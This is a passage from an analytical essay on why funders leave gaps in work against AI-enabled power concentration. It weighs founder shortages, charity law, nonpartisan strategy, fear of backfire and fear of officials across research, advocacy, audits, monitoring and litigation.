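Funders often say they lack good projects, and they act as if they believe it. Longview wrote that not enough people work directly on power concentration, and it created its career track partly for people without a firm proposal. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* offered seed funding, expert advice and help with setting up to people who had "no concrete idea for what to do". Funders wouldn't need to recruit like this if the field had many excellent unfunded plans.

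Coefficient has also changed how it looks for projects. When it closed its AI governance call in January 2026, it said it would put more staff time into finding important gaps and filling them itself. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced Project Tailwind, which encourages people to start more ambitious AI safety projects. Both moves suggest that open calls weren't producing enough of what Coefficient wanted, though they concern AI safety and governance in general.

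Other evidence suggests that good applicants are not scarce. Forethought said in its fundraiser that its job applicants had impressed it and that it might not be able to afford as many researchers as it wanted. It was seeking $3.9 million to cover an expanded budget until June 2027, and the expansion would have added about three people and $1 million a year. The European fund turned down 193 of its 201 applicants, although the rejected applications may have been weak. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34 million in 2025 after planning for at most $20 million, which it would be unlikely to do if applicants were disappointing.

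A shortage mainly of founders would explain these facts. An established group such as Forethought can find more good researchers than it can pay, while hardly anyone offers to start an organization that would test military models or draft surveillance law. This shortage has affected Forethought too. It planned to hand its work on military command structures to better-placed organizations, which helps only if such organizations exist and want the work.

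The rules of some funding calls may add to the shortage. Coefficient discouraged applicants from founding new organizations with broad aims and preferred researchers who worked with an established institution. That makes sense for a funder that wants reliable results, but a field this young has few established institutions. Longview was more open to new organizations.

Funders' preferences may also partly explain the shortage, as in the dispute over right-of-center AI policy. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* criticizes many nonprofits' dependence on one funder, and its author recalls strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" The post covers Coefficient's grantees in general and doesn't say that anyone abandoned a project on power concentration.

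80,000 Hours and Forethought both describe a shortage of work on this problem, but their assessments aren't fully independent. 80,000 Hours wrote that nobody knows yet what works "because so few people have tried anything". It also told Forethought that Forethought's research was one of the main influences on how it ranks problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent assessments would be.

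### Is nonpartisan caution good strategy?

A funder might avoid partisan work even if the law allowed it and no official could retaliate. A limit on military AI has to survive changes of government, and officers are more likely to respect a rule that both parties voted for. If voters come to see warnings about AI-enabled authoritarianism as a complaint about one president, his supporters may reject safeguards they would want against the next president. Coefficient takes this view, calling AI governance "a bipartisan issue" and welcoming proposals from across the political spectrum.

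The Survival and Flourishing Fund argues in *S-Process Tracks* that left- and right-leaning movements each champion certain values, and that reviewers who look for bipartisan agreement may neglect both sets. It therefore created separate panels for fairness and freedom, each with reviewers committed to that value. It describes a free society as one where people needn't fear arbitrary interference from those in power, which is close to what anti-authoritarian AI work tries to protect.

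The panels seem to have affected who got money. Encode, a youth advocacy group that OpenAI later subpoenaed, received $504,000 of its $516,000 on the freedom panel's recommendation and only $12,000 on the main panel's. The fund warns that its panels often made recommendations in each other's areas, and the main panel may have recommended less because it expected the freedom panel to fund Encode. Even so, a nonprofit considered only by the main panel might have received very little.

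A funder who wants a lasting law should be eager to fund groups that Republicans trust, while one who is simply afraid of politics should avoid them along with all other political groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* lists support for a faith-based project in Utah and for a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project at an institute that studies marriage and parenting. These grants look strategic. Good Ventures' earlier refusal to fund some right-of-center work does not look strategic by this test, though it may have had other reasons.

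A nonpartisan strategy gives funders good reason not to back a candidate or frame a project as resistance to one leader, but little reason to avoid lawsuits, agency rules or bills, since people can pursue all of these with allies in both parties.

### Does fear of backfire explain the pattern?

80,000 Hours advises people in the field to prefer work that would be hard for a power-seeker to misuse, such as transparency measures and audits of AI models. It considers it more dangerous to publish detailed accounts of how a takeover could happen, because someone might follow them. It also suggests milder language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs".

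The published record looks more like the reverse of this advice, which would have led funders to pay for audits first and be wary of threat modeling. Longview named threat modeling in its first priority area, and the Future of Life Institute paid a group to model how power could become locked in. The count includes no grant specifically for auditing models for secret loyalties. Longview also requires companies and other for-profit grantees to publish what they produce with its money, unless they have a legitimate security reason not to. So the danger of giving people ideas doesn't explain the general preference for research.

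Fear that a project would backfire could still explain some refusals that leave no record. For example, a careful funder could reject a badly designed registry of model weights because a government might use it to control what companies train. If a funder paid for a study and then asked the author to keep it private, the grant would probably not appear in any public list either.

### Which explanation fits each gap

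Charity law is enough to explain why foundations spend nothing on elections. Other donors spent tens of millions of dollars of taxed money on the midterms but rarely focused on concentrated power. They mostly had other priorities, above all the safety and regulation of the most advanced models. Charity law doesn't explain their choice, and nonpartisan strategy doesn't explain it well, because they had already chosen to enter politics.

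A shortage of proposals is the explanation that best fits the lack of campaigns for laws against AI-enabled takeovers. Advocacy groups received $3.3 million for work on AI policy, and the law lets charities do some lobbying, but there are still few bills against such takeovers to campaign for. Funders turned down the Center for AI Policy, which shows that they can be hard to please, but its bills were about AI safety. The best evidence against this explanation would be a competent group with a workable bill on, say, military AI that asked several funders for money and got none, but no such case is public.

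Technical tests of whether AI models have secret loyalties or would follow unlawful orders again seem to be limited by a shortage of people, and also by limited access to models. Charity law doesn't restrict the work, and 80,000 Hours rates audits among the measures least likely to backfire. The subject doesn't have to be partisan either, since a secretly loyal model would threaten whichever party its owner opposed. Funders could pay to train more engineers, but those engineers would still need access to the models, which only the developers can grant.

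Advice to companies may only look underfunded. Forethought uses private money to advise companies, and a company that asks for confidential advice has no reason to announce it. The public record can't show whether advisers tell companies things they don't want to hear.

Monitoring is a better place to look for the effects of funders' fear of officials. The groups in the count watch AI companies at least as closely as they watch governments. AI Lab Watch, for example, tracks how developers handle safety. If financial ties dominated funders' decisions, shareholders such as Tallinn would avoid paying for this work. If fear of officials dominated, funders would prefer monitoring companies to tracking how federal agencies use AI, which is roughly the pattern in the count. The evidence is thin, because government systems are often secret and so harder to study. The Future of Life Institute also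 did pay for journalism about AI companies' influence on military systems. Longview's awards could provide a better test, since it invited projects of both kinds in the same area.

Litigation is the hardest gap to explain. Lobbying limits don't apply to it and it doesn't need a majority in Congress, but suing the government publicly exposes the plaintiff and its donors. Fear of that exposure would explain the small sum in the count. So would a lack of cases, because federal courts generally require a plaintiff to show an actual or imminent injury, and most of the abuses that people in this field worry about haven't happened yet. The Future of Life Institute invited work on legal remedies but described no lawsuit among its grants, which fits either explanation. Existing government surveillance offers the clearest test, because people can already show that they are harmed by it. If new AI groups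 with strong surveillance cases can't find donors while research groups of similar quality can, a lack of cases doesn't explain the gap.

The risk of backfire explains the lack of funding for public campaigns about an AI-enabled takeover better than it explains the other gaps. Such campaigns bring the publicity that 80,000 Hours warns about, and a careless slogan is hard to take back. Humanity AI's library program avoids that risk by asking people how they want AI used instead of warning them about anyone in particular. The tight limit on grassroots lobbying matters less than it may seem, because a charity can warn the public as much as it likes as long as it doesn't ask people to press their legislators.
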